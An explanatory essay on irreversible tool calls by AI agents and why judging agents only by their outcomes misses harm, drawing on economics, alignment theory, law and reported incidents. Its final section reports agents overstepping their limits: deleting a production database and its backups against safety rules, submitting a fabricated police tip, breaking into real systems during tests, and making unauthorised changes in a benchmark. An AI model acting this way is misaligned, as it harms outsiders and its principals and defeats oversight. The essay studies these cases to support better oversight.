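# Irreversible actions and the limits of judging AI agents only by their final results

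## When does judging an agent by its results work?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Each action, such as deleting a file or sending a message, is a tool call. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Principals oversee agents in two main ways. Judging by results means relying on measures taken after the work has ended, such as money saved, orders filled or complaints received, without inspecting the steps that led there. Prior review means that a person or a system must approve a step before the agent carries it out. The choice between them matters most for irreversible actions. An action is irreversible if those who would have to restore the earlier state cannot do so without unacceptable expense or effort. Signing a binding contract is usually irreversible, and so is sending confidential data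 to an outsider. Principals who rely on quarterly figures may discover such a mistake months after the harm occurred.

Suppose a firm hands its routine buying to an AI agent. The agent compares suppliers, asks for quotes, places orders and pays invoices. It makes 10,000 tool calls a month, about 80 of them irreversible. Management judges it on quarterly savings against last year's prices. These figures are illustrative, but the share of irreversible calls comes from the 0.8% estimate in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude.

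### Why principals look at results

Economists and organisation theorists have long studied whether to judge human agents by their behaviour or their results. *Control* (Eisenhardt, 1985) brings their two literatures together. A principal who can observe what an agent does should pay for the right behaviour. One who cannot must either pay for information about behaviour, through budgets, reports or another layer of managers, or reward outcomes. Rewarding outcomes has its own cost, because a diligent agent may be unlucky and will want a premium for bearing that risk. In a field study of how 54 shops paid their sales staff, Eisenhardt found that the pay scheme depended strongly on how programmable the job was, meaning how fully someone could specify the right behaviour in advance.

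Eisenhardt notes that when an agent is not averse to risk, the choice between judging it by behaviour and judging it by outcomes depends on which is easier to measure. An AI agent fits this case because it has no salary to lose, and if it works fast, outcomes are nearly always easier to measure.

Ignoring an agent's steps still loses information that could be useful. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that, in a standard model of a principal and a human agent, any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can be used to write a contract that leaves both parties better off than one based on the payoff alone. The result doesn't account for the effort of getting that information, and Holmstrom assumed that watching everything is generally "either impossible or prohibitively costly". So a principal who looks only at results usually saves effort,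 and the more effort this saves, the stronger the case for it.

Judging AI agents by their results saves a great deal of time. Spending one minute checking each of the purchasing agent's calls would take 10,000 minutes a month, or about 167 hours. That is roughly a full-time job, so the firm would need an inspector in place of the buyer it no longer employs. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that agents working at superhuman speed and scale are costly to monitor, and that relying heavily on human oversight defeats the purpose of having them.

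In about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each user instruction led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Users whom a classifier rated as experts in their task got about 12 actions per instruction and novices about five, so the people best able to check the work also had more of it to check. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the heaviest one per cent of internal users of Codex, the company's coding agent, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day by running agents in parallel, which is more than anyone can watch in real time.

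Approving each step as it comes up spreads the same burden over the day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that in Claude Code this meant dozens or hundreds of security decisions daily, often in the middle of other work. Each review takes up the reviewer's time and also holds up other agents waiting for an answer. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled a manager who checks on several purchasing agents only now and then and can answer at most one question per period. They showed that the best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal.

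Many users settle between the two forms of oversight. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems a sensible way to supervise code editing, where a bad edit can usually be reversed. It helps much less when the agent emails a supplier, because a user who interrupts after the email is sent is too late to stop it.

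### Correction, deterrence and repair

A principal can use results for correction, deterrence and repair. When the firm sees that savings have fallen, it can find out why and correct the agent by changing its instructions or having the underlying model retrained. Deterrence works on an agent that expects rewards or penalties to follow from results, although Kolt doubts that AI systems respond to these as people do. For repair, the principal learns from a measured loss what went wrong and how much it cost, and therefore what to restore or whom to ask for compensation.

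Judging by results can motivate an agent beforehand, repair damage or improve later decisions, but doing one of these doesn't ensure the others. In Holmstrom's model, the human agent acts once, the payoff arrives, and the two parties divide it. The agent has no second round in which to behave better, so payment by results works only through what the agent expects beforehand. A refund from a supplier repairs an overpayment but leaves the agent just as likely to overpay again. Retraining improves the agent's later decisions without undoing the earlier ones.

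Principals mostly judge AI agents by their results in order to correct them. This works only if each decision does little damage before the principal can react, the damage shows up in what the principal measures, and someone can repair or compensate for it. Correction alone can't do that last part, because it changes only the agent's later decisions.

Judging a purchasing agent by its savings works well when its mistake is paying 4% too much for printer paper. The sum is small, it lowers the savings figure, and next quarter's savings can cover it. The method works poorly if the agent sends one bidder's confidential prices to another bidder. The savings figure may even rise, since the second bidder now knows exactly which prices to undercut. The first bidder's loss doesn't appear in the firm's accounts until that bidder finds out, and the firm can't undo the disclosure.

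### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Judging an agent by its results works only if each decision can do little damage. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) makes this requirement precise. It calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions", so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to isolate one part of the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, which is finding a good objective to train them on. In a low-stakes setting, developers can keep retraining a system on the situations it encounters and don't need to foresee every strange case, because the mistakes it makes while adapting do little damage.

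The formal version supposes a system that makes T decisions in sequence. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system makes decision y at step t and is aligned, meaning that it acts as intended, at every later step. Three quantities then define the setting:

- ρ (rho) is an upper bound on Uₜ(y) − Uₜ(y′), the difference that any one decision can make.
- k is the latency. Developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it has to make decision t + k, so k is the number of decisions that go by before retraining catches up.
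- The target is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would have achieved. The O means "up to a constant factor".

ρ is based on the assumption that the system behaves well at every later step, so it excludes any harm that the system could undo by doing so. If the system deletes a file that has a backup, it can restore the file in a few minutes, and ρ does not rise. The same tool call raises ρ when it deletes the only copy, because the file's value is lost.

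To argue that retraining can meet the target, Christiano starts with a run in which every decision is aligned and replaces those decisions one at a time with the system's actual ones. Each replacement loses at most ρ in utility, and these losses add up exactly to the total loss. It is therefore enough to keep the sum of the single-step shortfalls small, and online learning theory has a standard result for this. If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill always leads to the bottom), a learner that adjusts a little after each of T rounds falls behind the best fixed choice by a total that grows only as √T, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. Christiano works this through for k = 1 and expects larger values of k to behave similarly. Neural networks have non-convex loss functions, so the bound is not proved for them, but Christiano gives informal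 reasons to expect something similar.

For example, if ρ = $100 and k = 1,000, at most $100,000 is at risk before correction takes effect. A firm with a large purchasing budget can absorb a loss of that size.

The average loss per decision falls only slowly as decisions accumulate. If the constant factor is 1, the average loss is ρk/√T, which is $100 after a million decisions, no better than the worst case that ρ already allows. It falls to $10 only after 100 million. At 10,000 calls a month, the purchasing agent would take more than eight years to reach its first million. For a single firm the useful quantity is ρk, and Christiano regards the bound as meaningful only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

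The firm has some control over k. If it acts only on quarterly figures, about 30,000 calls take place between corrections, and at $100 each the amount at risk is $3 million. Acting on weekly figures reduces that to about $230,000. When every decision is small, the firm can therefore correct problems sooner by measuring results more often, without inspecting individual steps.

Now suppose one decision is worth $50 million, such as a long-term supply agreement that the firm cannot leave. Because ρ is a maximum over all decisions, this decision sets ρ for the whole sequence. With k = 1,000, the product ρk becomes $50 billion, so the bound is still true but useless. Measuring more often no longer helps either, because the agreement would still cost the firm $50 million even if it could retrain the agent after every call (k = 1).

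A principal can respond by changing which decisions the agent can make. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and hands over something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. These restrictions are meant to ensure that no small number of bad actions can cause an unacceptable outcome, so that the rest of the argument can rely on continual retraining. Buhl and colleagues accept that the argument fails where a few errors can do great harm, and they expect this to be the case for the most dangerous superhuman systems. The purchasing firm can do something similar on a smaller scale. If it stops the agent from handling the $50 million agreement, or requires a review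 before the agreement goes through, the old value of ρ applies again to the remaining calls.

Judging an agent by its results can fail even when every decision is small. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He argues that AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people cannot understand what the systems are doing, because the situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that no one understands. His bound does not rule this out, because the argument for it assumes a perfect objective that registers the full effect of each decision. Quarterly savings do not capture all of those effects.

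Buhl and colleagues account for an imperfect objective by adding a second term to the bound, which becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the share of cases that the system still gets wrong after training has done all it can. The added term grows in proportion to T, so the average loss no longer shrinks to zero. If the purchasing agent makes a $100 mistake in 1% of its calls, and the mistakes never show up in the savings figure, the firm loses $10,000 a month for as long as the agent runs, even if someone checks that figure every week.

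The agent's 80 irreversible calls a month raise both difficulties. Many of them must be harmless. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and most emails do no harm. A few calls may have a very large ρ, and the savings figure is a poor guide to which ones. For example, a supply contract with a low first-year price and no exit clause raises measured savings in the quarter the agent signs it.

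## What makes an action irreversible?

An email to a customer and a $50 million supply agreement are both irreversible, but an apology can often repair the harm from a bad email, while a bad agreement may cost the firm money for years. Before deciding which of its agent's 80 irreversible calls a month to review, the firm has to work out how much of the harm from each one it could repair.

### Restoration, compensation and unrecoverable loss

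Restoration brings back the earlier state. Compensation makes up for a loss with money or another substitute but leaves the state as it is. The unrecoverable loss is the part that neither one covers. Suppose the purchasing agent deletes the firm's supplier database, which would cost the firm $100,000 if nobody did anything. Restoring the previous night's backup recovers $85,000 of that loss. An insurer pays $10,000 for the loss of orders that staff had entered since the backup. The remaining $5,000 is unrecoverable.

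Restoration takes work but removes the loss, whereas compensation only transfers it to whoever pays. In the example, the insurer is now $10,000 poorer. A principal has reason to care about this difference because the principal will often have to pay when an agent harms an outsider.

An action is irreversible if the earlier state cannot be restored with acceptable effort and expense, even if the action causes no unrecoverable loss. If an agent sells one of a firm's vans to an exporter, the firm cannot get that van back, but it may be able to buy an identical one with the proceeds. Reversible actions can also cause unrecoverable losses. Engineers may restore a crashed web shop within an hour, but customers who went elsewhere in the meantime may not return.

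Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose sorting tool calls into five levels by how far someone can undo them. They set three requirements for undoing an action with nothing lost. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is to undo the action must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first requirement.

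### By whom, at what cost and by when

A claim that an action is reversible should therefore specify who would reverse it, how much money or effort that would take, and by when. A manager who notices a deletion may be unable to undo it, while a system administrator could restore the data in five minutes. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, that supplier can return the money the same day, but the firm may need a lawsuit to recover it. The firm should judge how reversible the payment is by what it can do itself, since it cannot count on the supplier's goodwill.

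How much it is reasonable to spend on undoing an action depends on what is at stake. Retyping 20 lost invoices takes an afternoon, but retyping 200,000 might cost more than the records are worth. The same delete command can therefore be reversible on one folder and irreversible on another.

Many actions can be undone only for a limited time. Suppose the firm's storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days. A mistaken deletion can be reversed if someone notices it on day 3, but not on day 31. If such mistakes are spread evenly over a 90-day quarter and nobody notices them until the quarterly figures come out, two thirds of them can no longer be reversed. Waiting for final results to judge an agent can therefore make a reversible mistake irreversible.

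People may also no longer want the earlier state back. Waghmare and Sufi edited small test files, in some cases let a second writer change them afterwards, and then tried to undo the first edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. A merging procedure kept that work when it was in a separate paragraph, and left the conflict unresolved when the two edits overlapped. In their database tests, removing a table that the agent had created similarly made the database look as it had before, but destroyed a row that someone else had since added. The longer an agent's mistake stays in place, the more work other people build on it and would lose if someone reversed it.

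### Is every action irreversible?

One objection to calling only some actions irreversible is that time moves in one direction, so no action can be taken back. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, accepts this within limits. Someone who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon for good, and a couple who divorce will still have been married for a time. Any act is irreversible by definition if we describe it narrowly enough, as exactly what someone did at that moment.

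Sunstein replies that people who worry about irreversible harm specifically mean a large change that can be reversed only at great expense, if at all. Irreversibility is then a matter of degree, depending on the cost of reversing the change. Developed land can often be returned to its former condition, and even a lost forest can regrow, although the cost may be prohibitive. The reply works, but it leaves no sharp natural line between reversible and irreversible actions. A firm that wants a line for its agent has to draw one, for example by treating any action that would cost more than $10,000 to undo as irreversible.

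How hard an action is to undo is also separate from how much harm it does. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein points out, but people don't take special precautions against it. Courts in the United States draw a similar distinction when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the existing situation until the trial. The harm must be both irreparable and serious. Most of the purchasing agent's emails are likewise irreversible but do little harm.

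### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) is an early attempt to express the degree of irreversibility in a formula. It deals with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Earlier researchers had tried to keep such agents from making their starting state unreachable. That rule treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad, since the agent can't return to the starting state in either case.

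The formula starts from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and E is the expected value. A state the agent can reach quickly scores close to 1, and one it can never reach scores 0. When γ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y from x.

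Relative reachability then compares the state s after the agent's action with a baseline state s′, in which the agent did nothing:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in S, the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. The result is the average loss of reachability caused by the action. Gains in reachability count as zero, so they cannot offset losses. The agent's reward for the step becomes r − β·d, where r is the task reward and β sets the weight of the penalty d. With a suitable β, an agent will walk round a vase to avoid breaking it but will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

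For example, a folder that can hold two files, A and B, has four possible states: both files, only A, only B, and neither. The agent can delete either file with one call and, if there is a backup, restore either with one call. The baseline is the state with both files, and from there the agent can reach all four states.

Suppose there is no backup and γ = 1. After deleting A, the agent can reach only two states, "only B" and "neither". It has lost two of the four states, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If it then deletes B, it has lost three, so d = 3/4 = 0.75. The older measure, 1 − R(s; s′), equals 1 in both cases.

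| What the agent does | Discount γ | Older measure | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes A, no backup | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deletes A and B, no backup | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Deletes A, with a backup | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes A, with a backup | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

In the last row the penalty is small but not zero, because restoring A takes a step.

The baseline also resolves the objection about time. States that would have become unreachable anyway can't be reached from either s or s′, so the agent isn't penalized for losing them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a dish moves along a belt towards a customer. Once the customer eats, nobody can restore the starting state. Agents trained on relative reachability took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating when the penalty compared each state with the start, but left it alone when the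 comparison was with doing nothing.

In another test, an agent had to move a box out of its way. It could take a short route that pushed the box into a corner, where it could not be moved again, or a slightly longer one that left the box movable. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route. Agents with the older penalty took the short route, as did agents with no penalty, because the older penalty was the same for both routes: each made the exact starting position unreachable.

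These were tiny grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact formula is impractical for anything much larger because it requires calculating the reachability between every pair of states. A firm would also care about money, but the formula counts only steps, so a return that takes one very expensive step counts as easy. It also gives every state the same weight, so losing a shopping list matters as much as losing the only copy of a signed contract. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding terms for cost and for the importance of each state.

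The measure rises with the amount of damage, but not in proportion to it. If the two-file example is extended to any number of files with no backup, deleting k of them gives d = 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first deletion accounts for half of the greatest possible penalty, and after ten deletions d is 0.999, so the next thousand add almost nothing. The measure also depends on what the designer includes in the description of a state. If the states record only the firm's own files, an agent that emails all of them to a competitor makes no state unreachable, so its penalty is zero.

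### How reversible steps add up

An agent can do something irreversible through steps that each look harmless. Suppose there are three copies of a file in different places. Deleting the first or second is reversible, because someone can restore the file from a remaining copy. Deleting the third is irreversible, even though the command and the content are the same. A reviewer who saw only the third deletion would have no reason to stop it.

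In other cases no single step is irreversible when the agent takes it, but the steps together are. If each order costs $500 to cancel and the firm can accept at most $10,000 in cancellation fees, 20 orders are reversible as a group and 21 are not. Sunstein describes the same pattern in greenhouse gas emissions, which accumulate in the atmosphere, so concentrations keep rising even while yearly emissions fall.

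Steps that are harmless on their own can also combine to do something irreversible. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and neither does opening a public web page. But an agent that has read the file can put its contents into the web address it requests, which reveals them to the site's owner. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore tracks the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, the software gives its most restrictive rating to every later call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved all the destinations beforehand.

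People's own behaviour can also prevent an action from being reversed. Sunstein discusses a 1989 ruling by Stephen Breyer, then a US appeals judge, about a government project that had gone ahead without a proper environmental assessment. Breyer argued that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one that has only begun, so work done before the assessment creates its own risk. Similarly, a firm whose agent has spent three months adapting its systems to one supplier could still switch, but becomes less likely to do so with each week that passes.

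### Contracts

Software can bind the firm that uses it to a contract. In the United States the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Under section 14, which appears in the Minnesota Statutes as *Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one, for instance when a customer freely clicks a button and has reason to know that it will complete a purchase. The ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms. Under these rules, the lack of human review does not by itself release anyone from a contract.

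A firm can sometimes disown an agreement that a human employee made without authority. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) asks whether the same could apply when an AI agent fills a gap in its instructions and goes beyond what its user intended. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott thinks the comparison with employees is mistaken. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reports that she regards an AI agent as an instrument its user deploys, not an agent in the legal sense. On that view, there is no separate person who could have exceeded their authority, so the firm is responsible for what the AI agent does.

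A US appeals court reasoned similarly in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, although the question there was who had accessed Amazon's computers, not who had formed a contract. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that on August 4, 2026 the court called Perplexity's shopping agent "a tool, not a person" for the purposes of the statute, and found that the customer had accessed the site.

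When both sides use software, a trade can be binding even if its price is an absurd mistake, as in the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, forgot to update one of its programs after changing some passwords, and the exchange ran short of orders. Two customers had traded with borrowed ether, and Quoine's system automatically closed their positions by buying ether at the best price on offer. The offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether whenever it lacked market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times that price, moving some 3,092 bitcoin to B2C2.

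Quoine noticed the trades the next day, cancelled them and reversed the entries. This technically restored the earlier state in full within a day, but it was a breach of contract, because Quoine had no right to cancel and its own terms described a filled order as irreversible. The case shows why a definition of irreversibility has to specify who is allowed to undo an action.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the two customers had made a mistake. Singapore law allows that defence if the other side actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term. It may also help if the other side should have known and took unfair advantage. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court's majority looked at the programmer's knowledge from the time of programming until the contracts were formed. It asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only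 someone acting under a mistake would accept the preset price, and meant to exploit that. The defence failed because the programmer had set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority added that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the contracts. It also observed that the parties could have agreed on a right to review or cancel such trades, but had not.

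The majority stressed that both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. An AI agent built on a language model may answer the same request differently on different days, so its developer's state of mind is weaker evidence about any particular deal. How a court would apply the test to such an agent is uncertain.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, prepared by the UN's commission on trade law (UNCITRAL), covers both kinds of system. The General Assembly endorsed it in December 2024, but it has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under the model law, an automated system's action counts as the user's own unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, and an unexpected outcome is no excuse by itself. An optional article bars the other party from relying on an action the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew, or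 could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

This exception would help the purchasing firm if its agent ordered 10,000 printers for an office of 12 people and the seller could see how small the office was. Plausible mistakes tend to be harder to undo. The exception would do little about a supply agreement with a low first-year price and no exit clause, for example, because the supplier has no reason to think anything went wrong.

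European law is less settled. *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was considering whether to build on the UN's model law or to issue recommendations and voluntary contract terms. The European Law Institute has been preparing such terms for deals between businesses, and *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft from May 2026.

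A firm can also owe money for what its software tells customers, even when no contract is in dispute. barnoldlaw (2024), a legal blog, quotes a Canadian tribunal's reasons in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, flew, and asked for the difference. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal found remarkable. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information on which they reasonably rely. Until Moffatt booked, Air Canada could have corrected the statement at no cost. After the flights, it could only compensate him, but this was a fairly complete remedy because his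 loss was the difference between two fares.

A firm can often still withdraw for a short time after its agent makes an offer. In common-law countries, an offer generally does not bind anyone until the other side accepts it. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a car dealer revoked its chatbot's offer to buy back a car in June 2026. To withdraw after acceptance, the firm needs a cancellation clause, the other side's consent or a legal defence such as mistake. Without any of these, it can either perform the contract or pay for breaking it. When two agents answer each other within seconds, there is almost no time to withdraw before acceptance.

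### Released data

Suppose the agent emails one bidder's prices to another. The firm can delete the message from its own server and, if the recipient cooperates, from the recipient's mailbox, but this does not remove copies already created by backups and forwarding or make anyone forget the prices. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put deliberately sending content to outsiders in their most severe class, even when the sender can delete the stored message, and they do not let an operator lower that rating.

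Deletion is also hard to verify. Sunstein (2018) notes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that outsiders may never be able to tell whether a repair was good enough. The firm can ask the second bidder to confirm in writing that it has deleted the email, but it cannot check every device or what people remember.

Some disclosures are much less harmful than others because the firm can make the information useless. If the agent posts a password, the firm can change it so that the leaked one no longer works. If the agent leaks bid prices before the deadline, the firm can cancel the tender and start again with new sealed bids, although this takes time and one bidder will still have a good idea of another's costs. A leaked medical record has no comparable remedy, because the patient cannot change their medical history. The number of recipients also matters. A leak to one known recipient who has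 signed a confidentiality agreement is contained, whereas anyone may have copied a document from a public website.

### Accidents

An agent that works only through software can still cause physical accidents, for example by changing the temperature limit on a cold store or ordering the wrong brake parts for a fleet of vans. If a machine breaks, the damage is mostly repairable. The firm can replace the part or buy another machine of the same model, which works just as well, so compensation can restore what the firm had, except for the production lost while the machine was down.

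Injuries vary far more in how reversible they are. A cut heals, but a crushed hand may never fully recover. Money can pay for treatment and lost earnings, but it can't restore the use of the hand. Death can't be reversed, and whatever a court awards goes to the survivors. Sunstein compares pollution that kills 200 people with pollution that makes 200 people ill. The deaths are the more serious harm, partly because they are irreversible.

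The same tool call can lead to any of these outcomes. If an agent disables a safety alarm because it keeps interrupting a delivery schedule, someone can quickly switch the alarm back on, but whether the action proves reversible depends on what happens in the warehouse while the alarm is off. A firm that rates the call by how easily it can reset the switch will greatly underestimate its risk.

### Scarce resources

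Money is the easiest scarce resource to replace, because any dollar will do in place of the one that the agent spent. But the agent may not be able to recover what it spends on a purchase. Sunstein explains that economists call an investment irreversible to the extent that its cost is sunk, meaning that the investor cannot recover it. Money in a bank account is fully recoverable, money spent on advertising is not, and vehicles and office equipment fall in between because they resell for less than they cost. If the agent buys a $40,000 van that the firm can resell for $30,000, only $10,000 is sunk. The size of the loss relative to the firm also matters, because a business that goes bankrupt over a bad purchase does not recover when prices improve.

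A firm cannot buy back a missed deadline. If its agent fails to submit a bid by noon on Friday, the contract goes to someone else unless the customer agrees to an extension. A laboratory agent that uses the last of a tissue sample on the wrong test has also destroyed something without a substitute, particularly if the patient has since died. Sunstein argues that people mean something similar when they call the loss of a species irreversible, in part because they value a species in a different way from money, so a payment does not replace it. He adds that such things are not infinitely valuable, and that people routinely trade them off against other goods. For example, a laboratory may reasonably use up a unique sample on the right test.

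Trust differs from all of these because only the person who stopped trusting can restore it. The bidder whose prices the agent leaked may accept a payment for the lost contract and still refuse to bid next year. The firm cannot change that with a larger payment, and regaining the bidder's trust may take years of dealings without a problem.

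## How often do AI agents do lasting harm while completing their tasks?

AI agents have deleted a live database, exposed confidential data and sent a false tip to the police, but no one knows how often they do lasting harm. Companies report the incidents they happen to discover, usually without saying how many runs went well. Experiments do record this, but the main ones count unauthorised or harmful actions without separating out the irreversible ones. Both kinds of evidence show how much people can miss if they check only an agent's finished work.

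### Incidents from 2026

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The same call deleted Railway's backups of the storage volume. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken.

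The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and halted some clients' business, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Railway at first seemed unable to recover the data, but Tom's Hardware reports that it restored it within days, apparently in full. PocketOS could not have restored the data itself, so it depended on Railway to reverse the deletion. A principal judging the agent by its results would have noticed the damage quickly because customers could not work, but too late to prevent it.

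In March 2026 Meta confirmed an incident that began when an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to help with a reply. The agent posted an answer without first showing the colleague a draft, according to Techzine. The answer was wrong, and when the employee followed it, a large amount of company and user data became visible for about two hours to engineers who weren't authorized to see it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

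Meta told The Guardian (2026) that nobody had mishandled user data and that a human could also have given bad advice. Meta could close the access again, but if an engineer had read something confidential, nobody could have undone that. A manager who counted answered questions would have recorded the incident as a success.

The false police tip took much longer to come to light. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. The agent submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes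 Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned purchases, logins and destructive submissions "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police system had flagged it as spam and nobody had investigated it, so there was little to repair. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That was partly luck, since detectives could have spent time on the tip that they would never get back. A check of results might have shown only a correctly completed web form.

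The longest delays come from security tests. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

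On July 23, Anthropic began the review that uncovered these cases, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August because its first search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic notified everyone affected. A break-in at an outside company does not lower a score that records only whether the agent finds the flag.

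| Incident | Time to harm | Time to discovery | What someone could restore | What results alone would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | 9 seconds | Within a day | The data, but not the lost business hours | An outage, soon afterwards |
| Meta forum post | As soon as an employee followed the advice | About two hours | The access limits | An answered question |
| False police tip | One form submission | 72 days | Little to restore, as nobody acted on the tip | A completed web task |
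| Security tests | During the test run | Up to about seven months | The outsiders' security, but not the secrecy of anything read | A score for finding the flag |

PocketOS's customers noticed the harm because they needed the database. In the police and security cases, the harm didn't affect anything that the people running the agent were measuring, and they discovered it by reading records of the agent's steps. Someone who kept no such records, or never read them, might not have found out.

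Some incident reports are also wrong. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error, a failed backup and no AI involvement. The raw footage survived, but TV4 had to recut the series and postpone its launch to 2027. An estimate of how often agents do harm, if based on news reports, would include some false cases like this one and miss real ones that nobody has discovered.

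### Side effects in office work

A run in which an agent completes its task and also causes unintended harm is a harmful success. To find out how common such runs are, researchers have to score the task and the harm separately. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does something close to this with SABench, a set of 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets (records of problems that a team is working on). Each task comes with goal conditions and a list of the changes that the user has authorised. A program replays the agent's changes on a copy of the starting data, checks the goal, and then looks for extra changes:

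D = W \ (A ∪ B)

W is the set of changes the agent made, A is the set of changes the user authorised, and B is a small set of harmless by-products, such as marking an answered email as read. The backslash means "except for those in". The run counts as a violation if D contains any changes.

In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a client's emailed complaint about a software fault, which also has an internal ticket. Four of the 11 models replied as asked but also added a comment to the ticket. The program scores this as a completed task with an unauthorised change, although a colleague might well have welcomed the comment.

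Each model attempted every task once, which gave 2,211 runs. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of them and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8% contained an unauthorised change.

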